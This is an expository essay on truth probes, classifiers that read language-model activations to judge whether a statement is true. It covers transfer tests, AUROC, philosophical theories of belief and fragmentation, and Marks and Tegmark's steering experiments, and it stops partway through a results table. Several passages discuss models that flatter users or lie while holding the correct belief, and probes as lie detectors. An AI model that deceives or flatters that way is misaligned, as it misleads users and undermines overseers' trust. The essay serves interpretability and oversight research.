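# Truth probes across contexts as a test of stable belief in language models

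## What a truth probe is and three ways to read its failures

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to estimate whether the statement the model is processing is true or false. Researchers build these probes because a model's answers are a poor guide to the information it holds. A model may give a false answer because it lacks the right one, or it may give a false answer despite having the right one, and the output usually looks the same in both cases.

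Probes tend to score very well on sentences like the ones in their training data. Their scores often collapse when "not" is added to those sentences, or when they are tested on another kind of question or in a long conversation. Researchers disagree about what the collapse means. The model may never have had anything as stable as a belief, it may have had a belief while the probe tracked something else, or it may have a belief that holds only in certain settings.

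### From a sentence to a list of numbers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in layers. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, illustrate this with the phrase "Mike Trout plays for the". The model cuts the phrase into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for "plays" can take in information from "Mike" and "Trout" but not from "for". A small neural network in the layer then transforms each token's list. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to compute a probability for every possible next token, such as "Angels".

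An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one token. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B, an open model. It has 32 layers, so an eight-token sentence produces 256 activations, each containing 4,096 numbers. Probe builders normally keep only one, from the last token (often the full stop), because only that position has received information from the whole sentence.

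Choosing the layer is harder. Early layers mostly process wording and grammar, and the last ones mostly help predict the next word, so many researchers pick a layer in the middle or a little later. Poulis and colleagues found that the best layer differs from task to task.

### Fitting the probe

Fitting a probe takes labelled sentences. For their simplest task, Poulis and colleagues ran 1,116 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" through the model, recorded the last activation for each, and kept another 478 statements for testing. Half of the statements in the full set were true. The probe never receives the sentence itself, only the 4,096 numbers. Theirs is a logistic regression:

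p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, μ is the average activation over the training set, and w is a list of 4,096 weights. The dot means to multiply each number by its weight and add up the products. The function σ converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1, so a total of 0 becomes 0.5 and a total of 2 becomes 0.88. Training adjusts w until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The trained w is the truth direction, a line in activation space along which true and false statements separate.

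*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes a simplified case in which an activation has two numbers instead of thousands, so each statement can be plotted as a dot. If the true statements gather on one side and the false ones on the other, an arrow from the false side to the true side is a truth direction.

There is an even simpler way to draw that arrow, and Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prefer it. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

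θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

If the true statements average (4, 2) and the false ones (1, 2), the difference-of-means direction is (3, 0), so the probe ignores the second number. Marks and Tegmark object that logistic regression can classify statements well even when its direction is wrong. If some other feature of the sentences varies across the data, and its direction is not at a right angle to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts w to cancel the interference. The tilt helps on similar data, but w no longer lines up with the direction along which the model represents truth.

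### Reading the scores

Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With a cutoff at 0.5, it gets four out of six right, an accuracy of 67%. Most of this research uses AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one and doesn't depend on a cutoff. Here the true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

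If all the scores move into the upper half without changing their order, the true statements might score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and the false ones 0.85, 0.60 and 0.55. The probe then classifies every statement as true, and its accuracy falls to 50%. The AUROC is still 0.89 because the order is the same, so the drop in accuracy comes only from the cutoff.

Inverting the original scores instead, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1 and so on, lowers the AUROC to 1/9, or 0.11. That is far worse than guessing, but the probe carries as much information as before, because reversing the scores again restores the AUROC to 0.89. A result reliably below chance is therefore an inverted reading. An AUROC of 0.5 is a different kind of failure, because reversing the scores would still give 0.5.

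### Where the idea came from

Truth probing in its present form goes back to *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022). Burns, Ye and colleagues worried that a model trained to imitate human text would learn human misconceptions, and that one trained to please human raters might learn errors the raters can't spot. In either case, the model could hold information about what is true that never appears in its output. So they searched the activations, without using labels, for what they called "implicit, internal 'beliefs' or 'knowledge'". Their method looks for a direction that gives opposite scores to the "yes" and "no" answers to the same question. Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, it reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration.

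A smaller experiment better explains the word "knowledge". Burns and colleagues put several wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seems to have retained the right answer while giving the wrong one. Two results weaken this interpretation. Correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the models, so the unusual format may have caused the drop. And a probe on the decoder, the half of UnifiedQA that writes the answer, also became less accurate, falling from 81.0% to 73.5%.

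*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, April 2023) argues that a model needs some internal notion of whether the last sentence was true to predict the next one well. After "The sun orbits the Earth", the next sentence is likely to be a correction, while after "The Earth orbits the sun", it is more likely to be about other planets. Azaria and Mitchell wrote or collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, trained a small neural network on the model's activations from five topics, and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, the average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b.

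Azaria and Mitchell based their claim about belief on testing their classifier on a topic left out of its training data. They reasoned that a classifier that had only learned what true sentences about cities look like should fail on animals, so success on an unseen topic meant that it was extracting the model's "internal belief". Transfer to new topics has been the main argument for using the word "belief" ever since. If success on a new topic is evidence for belief, failure in another context must also be evidence of something.

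On 245 sentences that OPT had written, their last-layer probe reached only 62% accuracy, but its AUROC was 0.76. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to about 0.87 brought the accuracy to 71%, so a shifted scale caused part of the failure, as in the example above.

### One direction for every context

A universal truth direction would be a single direction, at a suitable layer, that separates true statements from false ones whatever their topic, grammar or setting. Marks and Tegmark argued more narrowly that sufficiently large models represent the truth of factual statements along a line, and they deliberately limited their study to simple, uncontroversial statements.

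Researchers can test the claim directly with a transfer test, in which they fit a probe in one context and apply it unchanged in another. They often also fit a separate probe in each context and compute the cosine of the angle between the two probes' directions. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Neither number means much without a baseline. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) built classifiers that use only the letters and words of each statement, without a language model. On Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"), these classifiers score 99% for "larger than" and 97% for "smaller than", so a probe's score of 99% there is almost no evidence about the model. Transfer is a much better test. When Garg trained the wording classifier on both kinds of number comparison and tested it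 on Spanish–English translations, it scored 49%. Marks and Tegmark's probes scored 97% on the same transfer, which wording can't explain.

A failed transfer also needs a control. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used a probe trained on plain statements, but its experiments used a chat format, so the researchers first tested the frozen probe on plain true and false statements in that format. In the Llama model, the probe performed at chance in layers 24 to 30 and worked only in deeper layers. The researchers took their readings at layer 56. At layer 27, the change in format alone could have been mistaken for a dramatic loss of belief.

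### Three readings of a failed transfer

If the probe still fails with the controls in place, the absent-belief reading is that the model has no stable belief to find, only a collection of local cues, and that the probe picked up one of them.

On the poor-probe reading, the belief is stable, but the probe tracked something else that correlated with truth in the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to an image classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by the grass and the sand. They suggest that a truth probe might instead have found a property such as "true and contains no negation" or "true and commonly believed". Marks and Tegmark describe how tracking such a property can invert a probe's output. For example, a probe that tracks how closely "Paris" and "France" are associated could correctly label "Paris is in France" as true but give the same label to "Paris is not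 in France".

On the context-bound reading, the model has a belief-like state, but that state can differ between contexts. For example, if a story says that Paris is the capital of Germany, a model might process that claim as true until the story ends.

The readings make different predictions on three points.

| | Absent belief | Poor probe | Context-bound belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does joint training recover the signal? | No, or only in the contexts that went into the training mix | Yes, and in contexts outside the mix as well | A probe refitted inside each context works; one probe for all of them may not |
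| Do the model's answers change along with the reading? | Answers waver too, with no steady link to the reading | No, the answers hold while the reading moves | Yes, in the same direction |
| Does the reading return when the context ends? | There is no steady reading to return to | Yes, once the misleading feature is gone from the text | Yes, and the answers return with it |

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, base their argument on joint training, which means fitting one probe to examples from several contexts at once. A probe fitted to statements under an instruction to play a dishonest speaker had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, but a probe fitted to all of their contexts together did well on all of them. They conclude that when a probe fails to transfer, there may still be a general direction that the researcher has not found.

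*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) draws a similar lesson from a probe fitted to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, where each item is a question, a passage and an answer, but reached 0.99 when refitted on that dataset. Joint training also raised transfer to science and common-sense questions by 23 to 42 points in the three models with itemised results, but by at most 5.2 points in the older GPT-2 family. The paper treats a score below chance as a sign that a direction is present but points elsewhere.

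Both inferences are slightly hasty. Garg's wording classifier, trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", got every statement wrong. It doesn't use any model's activations, so this result can't be evidence of a truth direction. Marks and Tegmark's probe on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 scored 7% on the same transfer, and stand-in features could fully explain that score.

Success in joint training is ambiguous too. For example, if activations had two numbers each, true and false statements could sit at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in one context, and at (0, 1) and (0, −1) in another. A probe trained on either context would be useless in the other, but the direction (1, 1) would separate true from false perfectly in both by adding two unrelated signals. A joint probe that works on its training contexts therefore fits the poor-probe and context-bound readings equally well. Testing the probe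 on a context left out of joint training would be a harder test.

Comparing the probe's reading with the model's answers helps, provided the answers are sincere. A model may change its answer to flatter a user without changing its belief, and a good lie detector should then give a steady reading. Many transfer studies don't allow this comparison. Poulis and colleagues, for example, did not analyse their models' answers.

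Whether the reading recovers after the story ends is informative only within the same conversation, when the user has gone back to ordinary questions and the earlier text is still in the input. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that every new conversation starts the model in the same state, so recovery in a fresh chat is expected.

More than one reading can apply to the same model. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues' probe for plain city sentences had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions, but by the middle layers it handled them well. The early failure reflects a poor probe, or at least a poor choice of layer. In the same model, a probe they both fitted and tested on three-step arithmetic reached an AUROC of only 0.59 when the prompt asked whether the equation was correct. Refitting didn't help because there was little for a linear probe to find. They allow that the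 model may encode the answer in a non-linear or scattered form, but the simpler explanation is that it doesn't encode the answer at all.

### Information and belief

Even a probe that transferred to every context would not prove that the model believes what the probe reads. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. His nephew reverses every tip and forecasts the market accurately. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, and he goes on buying the wrong shares. Like the nephew, a researcher who flips an inverted reading, or refits a probe with fresh labels until it scores well, can get accurate answers from the model without learning what it believes.

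Levinstein and Herrmann borrow from Harding three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent truth in a neural network. The pattern has to carry information about truth, the model has to use it, and it has to be capable of being wrong. Comparing a probe's output with true/false labels tests only the first condition. Even that test doesn't fully isolate truth, because the probe is trained to match the labels and can learn any other property that matches them too. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* acknowledges that its probes may track coherence or likelihood.

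Whether a model uses the direction a probe finds is a separate question with its own experiments, and early results are mixed. Ying and colleagues found that adding their most general truth direction to the model's activations (steering) slightly worsened its answers. Herrmann and Levinstein list four requirements for a belief-like representation: accuracy on labelled statements, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use.

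## Whether a belief has to look the same in every context

A failed transfer is evidence about belief only if a belief ought to produce the same reading everywhere. The argument for that has four premises, in which P stands for any proposition, such as that Paris is in France:

1. *Belief*: the model believes P.
2. *One state*: if the model believes P, the same belief is active wherever P matters.
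3. *One encoding*: that belief appears in the activations in the same form each time.
4. *Right probe*: the probe has found that form and responds to nothing else.

If all four premises are true, a probe trained in one context should transfer to every other. If it doesn't, at least one premise is false, but the failure alone doesn't show which.

The belief premise is false on the absent-belief reading, the one-state premise is false on the context-bound reading, and the right-probe premise is false on the poor-probe reading. Levinstein and Herrmann questioned the right-probe premise, as did Ying and colleagues.

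All of these readings are compatible with a model encoding a belief the same way in every context. But a model could also hold a stable belief that P and encode it differently in different contexts. A probe that reads the belief correctly in its training context would then fail to transfer.

### The attitude and its encoding

The one-state premise is about the model's attitude, or whether it takes P to be true. The one-encoding premise is about the numbers that encode that attitude. Each premise can be true or false regardless of the other, which gives four combinations.

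A model's belief and the way it encodes that belief may both stay the same across contexts. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes experiments on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the same internal features became active for a concept whether the text was in English, French or Chinese. Those features represent concepts, not beliefs, but if a model handled truth in the same way, it would take Paris to be in France in all three languages and encode that identically. A truth probe trained on English would then also work on Chinese.

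A model may believe statements in two contexts but encode that belief differently in each. Suppose a model puts true statements about cities at +1 along some direction and false ones at −1, does the reverse for comparisons of numbers, and answers questions on both subjects correctly. A probe trained on cities and applied to numbers would have an AUROC of 0.

The attitude may change while the encoding stays the same. Suppose a user persuades the model that a list of true statements about cities is false and that their false counterparts are true. If the model still places whatever it takes to be true at +1, the statements that are actually true now sit at −1. The probe's AUROC, scored against the real facts, is again 0, but this time the probe correctly identifies which statements the model takes to be true.

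Finally, both the model's answer and the direction a probe finds may change. A model might call Pluto a planet in a quiz and deny it in an astronomy essay, and probes fitted separately in the two settings might find unrelated directions. A frozen probe fitted on the quiz would then give no useful information about the model's attitude in the essay.

The flipped encoding and the changed attitude produce identical scores, so they can't be distinguished by AUROC. They can be distinguished by the model's sincere answers, which stay correct if only the encoding flips but become wrong if the attitude changes. The claim that a model has a universal truth direction is therefore only about encoding. A model could have such a direction and still change its beliefs between conversations, or lack one and hold stable beliefs.

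### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein set out four standards that a representation should meet to count as a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Researchers tested models against all four in 2026, as the next section describes.

Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on subjects where the model ought to know the answers. True beliefs should help explain why the model performs so well, and if they don't, there is little reason to talk about beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, since anyone who controls a model's training data could trick it into believing falsehoods on good evidence. They chose truth because it is much easier to test. But the test statements have to be uncontroversial, so a probe can easily track common opinion instead of truth.

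Coherence means that the decoded beliefs are consistent with one another. A probe that gives "Paris is in France" 0.9 should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1. It should give "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same score. It should also work on compound sentences. Researchers can check coherence without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent believer's probabilities for the two should add up to 1. Coherence is too weak a test by itself, though, because a probe that tracked what most Westerners believe could also pass.

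Uniformity means that a model represents truth the same way across subjects, and that the same method decodes it. A model could have anything from a universal truth direction to no consistent direction even within a narrow subject. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall somewhere between these extremes.

Use means that the model draws on the representation when it produces its output. It is evidence of use if researchers push an activation towards "false" and the model's answers get worse. General tests are difficult because the effect of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. For example, having more true beliefs would help an honest model inform people but would help a deceptive model mislead them.

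Transfer across subjects directly tests uniformity, which has the loosest connection to belief of the four requirements. Herrmann and Levinstein call it "a pragmatic requirement", which makes a representation useful to the people studying it. They allow that a model might track truth piecemeal, and write that it would then have beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. They count a direction that flips with the subject as a different decoding scheme. The model that reverses its encoding for numbers therefore fails on uniformity, even though nothing is wrong with its attitudes.

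With better methods, researchers could decode beliefs the same way in every context without any change in the model. Marks and Tegmark found that probes work better at later layers as sentences become logically more complex. A researcher who could predict the right layer from the sentence could use one method for both simple and compound statements. Similarly, "reverse the score for number comparisons" is a valid decoding rule if the researcher knows beforehand which subjects need it. If she has to look up the right answers to find out, she learns nothing new from the probe.

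Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time. They note that philosophers agree much less about such requirements than about consistency at a single moment. They suggest only that some of a model's beliefs should perhaps survive new information within a conversation, citing Leitgeb's work on the stability of belief.

### What theories of belief make of a failed transfer

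On a dispositional account, a belief is a pattern in what someone would do, feel and think. Schwitzgebel's example, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. To hold it is to be disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them, and so on. An alien with the same dispositions would have the same belief, even if its inner workings were completely different. This account doesn't require a model to encode a belief the same way in every context, so a probe's failure to transfer between contexts doesn't matter unless the model's behaviour changes too.

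Since his account includes conscious experience, Schwitzgebel defines a second notion, belief*, that leaves it out. A model believes* P if it

- consistently affirms P when asked;
- often brings P up where it is relevant;
- rarely denies P or claims not to know;
- commonly draws the obvious conclusions from P;
- keeps these dispositions fairly stable unless it meets new evidence against P.

The stability of a model's answers has to be judged one proposition at a time. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel reported that ChatGPT 4.5 would reverse itself on whether waffles are better than eggs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, answered iron and a few lines later concluded that it was cobalt. On the capital of France, however, models were very stable. Much stronger models have replaced ChatGPT 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the need to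 judge each proposition separately doesn't depend on those two models.

Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs if beliefs and desires are the best explanation of its behaviour. They too can ignore activations, but they can't ignore that a small change in a prompt sometimes changes a model's behaviour completely, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any one goal. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, and they sketch two replies.

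One reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent. An agent playing chess with a user wants to win and has no interest in the poetry that another agent wrote the day before. On this view, beliefs have to stay the same within a conversation but can differ between conversations. Researchers usually give a model each of a probe's training statements separately, so each statement would belong to a different short-lived agent, and the probe could work only if all the agents shared an encoding. This consequence is strange but not absurd, since the agents all run on the same weights (the numbers that training fixes). But this reply doesn't explain cases where a model contradicts itself within a single answer, as Claude did about manganese.

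The other reply is that only the model's answers are unstable, not its beliefs. A model with constant beliefs and a constant goal, such as pleasing the user, might still say different things to different people. Its inconsistent answers would then be lies. This reply is too convenient unless a probe gives a steady reading while the answers vary, because otherwise any inconsistency could be explained as a lie.

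A probe's failure to transfer between contexts matters most to representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske. For them, believing P requires an internal state that represents P and plays the right part in producing behaviour. This doesn't require a single encoding, because two different patterns of activation could both meet the definition. Goldstein and Levinstein think a more serious problem for a representationalist would be a representation that didn't guide behaviour reliably from one prompt to another.

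Goldstein and Levinstein also separate what a model stores in its weights from what is active while it processes a prompt. The weights are the same in every context, but a truth probe reads only the activations. A model could therefore store the fact that Paris is in France without activating it for a given prompt. This is why the one-state premise includes the condition "wherever P matters". If P doesn't matter to the prompt, a probe's failure to detect it is no evidence against the belief.

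Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a belief is defective if it is false, a condition that transfer can't test. Imagination doesn't meet this condition, because there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. Pretraining, in which a model only learns to predict text, shapes internal states to be good at prediction, so a false state that predicts the text well isn't defective. They conclude that models with no other training don't generally have beliefs, even if they represent the world. Further training for truthfulness might supply what is missing, as might a camera or text selected for being true. On this view, a probe that transferred perfectly in a purely pretrained model would have found a representation of truth but no belief.

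The same paper offers a way to measure a model's attitude without a probe. Ask "Is it the case that P?" and add up the probabilities the model gives to all the ways of saying yes (a) and all the ways of saying no (d). The model's credence, or strength of belief, is

cr(P) = a / (a + d)

If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to yes, 0.2 to no and 0.2 to evasive replies, its credence is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Researchers could ask the question in several contexts to see whether the attitude changes, regardless of whether the encoding does. Hofweber and colleagues warn that the method fails for models that can lie, which are unfortunately also the models people most want to probe.

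### Believers who contradict themselves

Some philosophers would take a bad enough failure of coherence as proof that there was never a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein report that Davidson and David Lewis both made coherence a precondition for having any beliefs. For Davidson, states that don't fit in with the rest aren't beliefs. On this holist view, a model whose attitudes changed arbitrarily with the context would fail the belief premise. Herrmann and Levinstein have some sympathy with this view. They wouldn't know what to say a model believed if it gave very different credences to "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven".

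Hofweber and colleagues argue that if a model is the kind of thing that can have beliefs, its contradictions are mistakes and don't show that the beliefs are missing. We can criticize a person with contradictory beliefs as irrational only because the person has beliefs. The same criticism makes no sense for a toaster, because the standards of rationality don't apply to it.

The disagreement is partly about how many contradictions are too many. Almost everyone has a few contradictory beliefs, as Lewis himself did, and a system that contradicted itself about everything would be impossible to interpret. Neither side says where between these two cases the limit is.

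### Belief in fragments

Lewis reported in 1982 that he used to believe Princeton's Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, the railway ran roughly north–south, and the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines how Lewis would behave. When someone asks him which way is north, he points across the street if he is on Nassau Street and along the track if he is on the train. Wherever he is, he expects to get from one to the other by walking at right angles to them.

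Egan argues that Lewis acts on one consistent map of the town when he is on the street and on another when he is on the train. He rejects the view that Lewis has a single contradictory picture, because Lewis doesn't choose directions at random or take up exotic geometry. Egan therefore compares belief to an atlas, an image he takes from Seth Yalcin. A full description of the believer has to include when he uses each map, or fragment. Both maps show the street and the railway as parallel, but they differ on which way is north.

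Fragmentation accepts that the subject has beliefs but denies that they form a single state. It also partly reconciles Lewis's admission that he held inconsistent beliefs with his requirement that beliefs be coherent, since each fragment is coherent even though the fragments together are not.

Fragments need not correspond to places. In another of Egan's examples, Lucille can't answer "What was the name of the youngest von Trapp child?" but says "Yes, of course" to "Was the youngest von Trapp child's name 'Gretl'?" Both questions require the same information. Most truth probing resembles the second question, because the researcher supplies the complete statement. A probe that outputs "true" at the end of a sentence about Gretl doesn't show that the model could have produced her name.

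Egan also borrows Robert Stalnaker's case of a chess player who makes excellent moves while sincerely giving terrible advice. The player does both at once, so which fragment guides an action has to depend on the kind of behaviour as well as the situation.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue in *The Fragmentation of Belief* (2021) that people keep information in separate memory stores and remove contradictions within a store, but not automatically between stores. In one of the experiments they rely on, by Johnson and Seifert (1994), people read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth message said that the room where the fire started contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and the sixth retracted this. More than 90% of the readers later remembered the correction, yet 90% still mentioned the paint or the gas in their answers about the fire.

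Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that people believed both the claim and its correction, and that the type of question determined which belief they used. A simpler possibility is that people went back to blaming the paint because the correction removed the only explanation of the fire without offering another.

Experiments on conditioning are closer to a transfer test. A dog learns in one room that a bell means food, then learns in a second room that it no longer does. Back in the first room, the dog salivates at the bell again without new training. Bendaña and Mandelbaum attribute this to the dog opening a new fragment in the second room, which left the old one unchanged. The context-bound reading predicts that a language model would likewise revert when returned to the original context.

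Their theory also casts doubt on the idea that each belief has only one encoding. It allows a mind to store copies of the same belief in different fragments and to revise one copy without the others. If language models do anything similar, a probe could find one copy of a belief and miss the rest.

### Whether fragments explain anything

Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that fragments only redescribe the behaviour they are supposed to explain. They don't match any division that psychologists have found in memory. Whether someone recalls a fact depends heavily on cues, and a cue can bring back one fact but not another from the same memory system. A picture of an octopus may remind someone of facts about octopuses but not spiders.

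Norby then asks what it means for a fragment to be active. The only available answer is that its beliefs are guiding behaviour, so the rule "people act on a belief when its fragment is active" just means that people act on a belief when they act on it.

A weaker rule would be that people act on their beliefs in some circumstances. Norby replies that people also act in some circumstances on things they don't believe. Suppose someone says, "The man with the gold tooth stole my hat." A listener who knows that the tooth isn't gold may still accept the description for the rest of the conversation and talk about "the man with the gold tooth."

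Both objections apply to reading probe failures as signs of context-bound belief. Positing a new fragment of belief whenever a probe fails only renames the failure. A model that treats a claim as true until a story ends may merely accept the claim, as an actor does in a role, without believing it.

Egan takes the threat of triviality seriously and says a theory needs a limit on how finely it can divide fragments. One option is to require fragments to correspond to real structures in the mind. Bendaña and Mandelbaum take this option and propose rules for when fragments open. For example, a new environment opens a new fragment, and a reminder reopens an old one.

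They support the rules with an experiment by Hupbach and colleagues (2008), in which people memorised twenty everyday objects and later a second set. Some people were reminded of the first set and learned the second in the same room. When they later tried to list the first set, they included many objects from the second, but they didn't include objects from the first when listing the second. People who got no reminder and learned the second set in a different room made far fewer errors, about equally in both directions. If the reminder reopened the first fragment and the second set was added to it, we would expect errors mainly when people listed the first set.

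Norby also answers this, arguing that once psychologists know what triggers each belief, the triggers are the whole explanation and the fragments are superfluous. The best reply is that beliefs in the same fragment should become active together and stay consistent with one another, which a list of separate triggers doesn't predict.

Researchers can check whether a single fragment explains a change in several answers more directly in a language model than in a person. Suppose a long conversation changes a model's answers about ten related claims. If a single fragment is responsible, a probe fitted on five of the claims inside the conversation should predict the model's answers on the other five. Correcting one claim should also change the answers that depend on it. If each answer changes independently, "fragment" is only a label and Norby is right.

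This reply answers the charge of triviality, but it doesn't separate belief from acceptance, since things that people merely accept can also be coherent. To tell the two apart, it would help to know whether the original attitude still affects behavior. The listener who went along with the gold tooth would still describe the man correctly to the police. Likewise, a model that has only accepted a claim should still rely on the truth in some of its other behavior.

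### When a reading ought to change

Even a believer with a single map of the world should redraw it when there is new evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein give the standard Bayesian rule, on which the new credence in P, after learning E, equals the old credence in P given E. Suppose a model is 90% confident that a museum opens on Mondays, and a user writes from the entrance on a Monday to say that it is closed. If the model would expect such a message with probability 0.02 when the museum does open on Mondays and 0.8 when it doesn't, its new credence should be

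(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.18

If a probe still read 0.9 after the message, either the model would have ignored good evidence or the probe would have missed the change. A transfer test can therefore demand the same reading only in a context C that has no bearing on P, so that

Pr(P | C) = Pr(P)

A probe's reading for a proposition P should normally stay the same when the text is translated into Spanish, switched from plain text to a chat format, or given some added small talk about the weather. It usually need not stay the same when a user asserts that P is false, because what people say is evidence. The sentence must also express the same proposition in both contexts. Adding "not" negates the proposition, so the reading should flip. Even identical wording can express different propositions, as "Paris is the capital of Germany" may be a claim about the world in a textbook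 but about the plot in a novel.

What counts as evidence also depends on what the model has learned. A model might have learned from old exam papers that oddly specific statements in true-or-false quizzes tend to be false. For that model, the quiz format is weak evidence against such statements, so a lower probe reading in a quiz would be sensible even if the researcher considered the format neutral.

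People also change their judgments without good reason. Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe a study by Fazio and colleagues (2015) in which people read false statements, such as that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. Reading a statement again made people more likely to think it was true, even if they could name the skirt correctly when asked. After one repetition, they judged as true about half of the statements they had known to be false. Repetition by itself is no evidence about what Scots wear, so these people failed a fair test of invariance. Yet it would be odd to conclude that they had never had a belief about kilts. If a belief must be the same state in every context without exception, humans don't meet that requirement, and a language model that occasionally fails it is no worse off than they are.

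## The case for a single truth direction

Marks and Tegmark made the first strong case for a single truth direction in 2023. They fitted probes to one kind of simple statement and showed that the probes worked on very different kinds. Then they changed a model's answers by shifting its activations along the directions they had found. The Meta Llama-2 models they studied are now several generations old, but later researchers still build on their methods and sets of statements.

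### From numbers to Spanish

Each of their main datasets follows one sentence pattern. In one dataset, each sentence assigns a city to a country. In another, each sentence translates a Spanish word into English, and in two more, each sentence compares numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. Other datasets contain negations of these sentences, or pairs of them joined with "and" or "or".

Marks and Tegmark tried to remove easy cues. They picked countries for the false sentences in proportion to how often each appeared in the true ones. China has many large cities, so if they had picked countries evenly, most sentences ending in "China" would have been true. Marks, who speaks Spanish, also checked the translations by hand and deleted words with more than one reasonable meaning.

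The most impressive transfer was from number comparisons to Spanish translations, where Garg's wording classifier later did no better than guessing. Probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons scored above 95% on the translations in the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models. This held whether the probes were fitted by logistic regression, difference of means, or Burns and colleagues' method, which uses no labels.

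A rival explanation was that the probes detected likely text rather than truth. In the translation dataset, the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability the 70B model gave it was 0.95. Negation reversed the correlation, to −0.63 for city sentences and −0.89 for translations. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives France the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false.

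To test this explanation, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on 10,000 pieces of text that stated no facts and ended in either the model's most likely token or its hundredth most likely. These probes did well on the translations but worse than chance on datasets where the false sentences were more likely than the true ones. A probe trained on statements about cities and their negations did better on negated translations. The models must therefore encode something about truth besides how likely the text is. They could still be encoding whether a statement is commonly believed, since all the statements were uncontroversial.

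Model size made a large difference. When Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations for number comparisons, those from the 7B model clustered by surface features, such as whether the statement contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", which fits the 7% transfer score above. In the 70B model, true and false statements separated along a common direction for both comparisons. Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models mostly represent surface features of a sentence and that larger ones build more general concepts, perhaps including truth.

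### Making a model call false statements true

A probe can read information that the model never uses, so Marks and Tegmark also intervened on the activations. To find out where to intervene, they ran the model on "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and on the same sentence with "Chicago", asking each time whether the statement was TRUE or FALSE. They then copied activations from the first run into the second, one layer and token at a time, to see which copies moved the answer from FALSE towards TRUE. The answer moved when they copied activations at the city's name, the end of the statement, or the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. The activations at the end of the statement seemed to store whether the whole sentence was true. In the 70B model, though, they found this pattern for cities but not for translations, so where a model stores this information may depend on the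 subject.

For the main experiment, they showed the model two labelled translations and then a third to label as TRUE or FALSE. Let D be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. They added the truth direction to the activations at the end of false statements, scaled so that the probe would take the average false statement for an average true one. They measured the effect as

effect = (D_false after − D_false before) / (D_true before − D_false before)

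An effect of 0 means nothing changed. An effect of 1 means the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. For example, if D averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and adding the direction raises the average for false statements to 0.45, the effect is 0.85. A reverse experiment subtracted the direction from true statements.

The table gives the effects on translations for difference-of-means directions from five kinds of training text.

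| Training text | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
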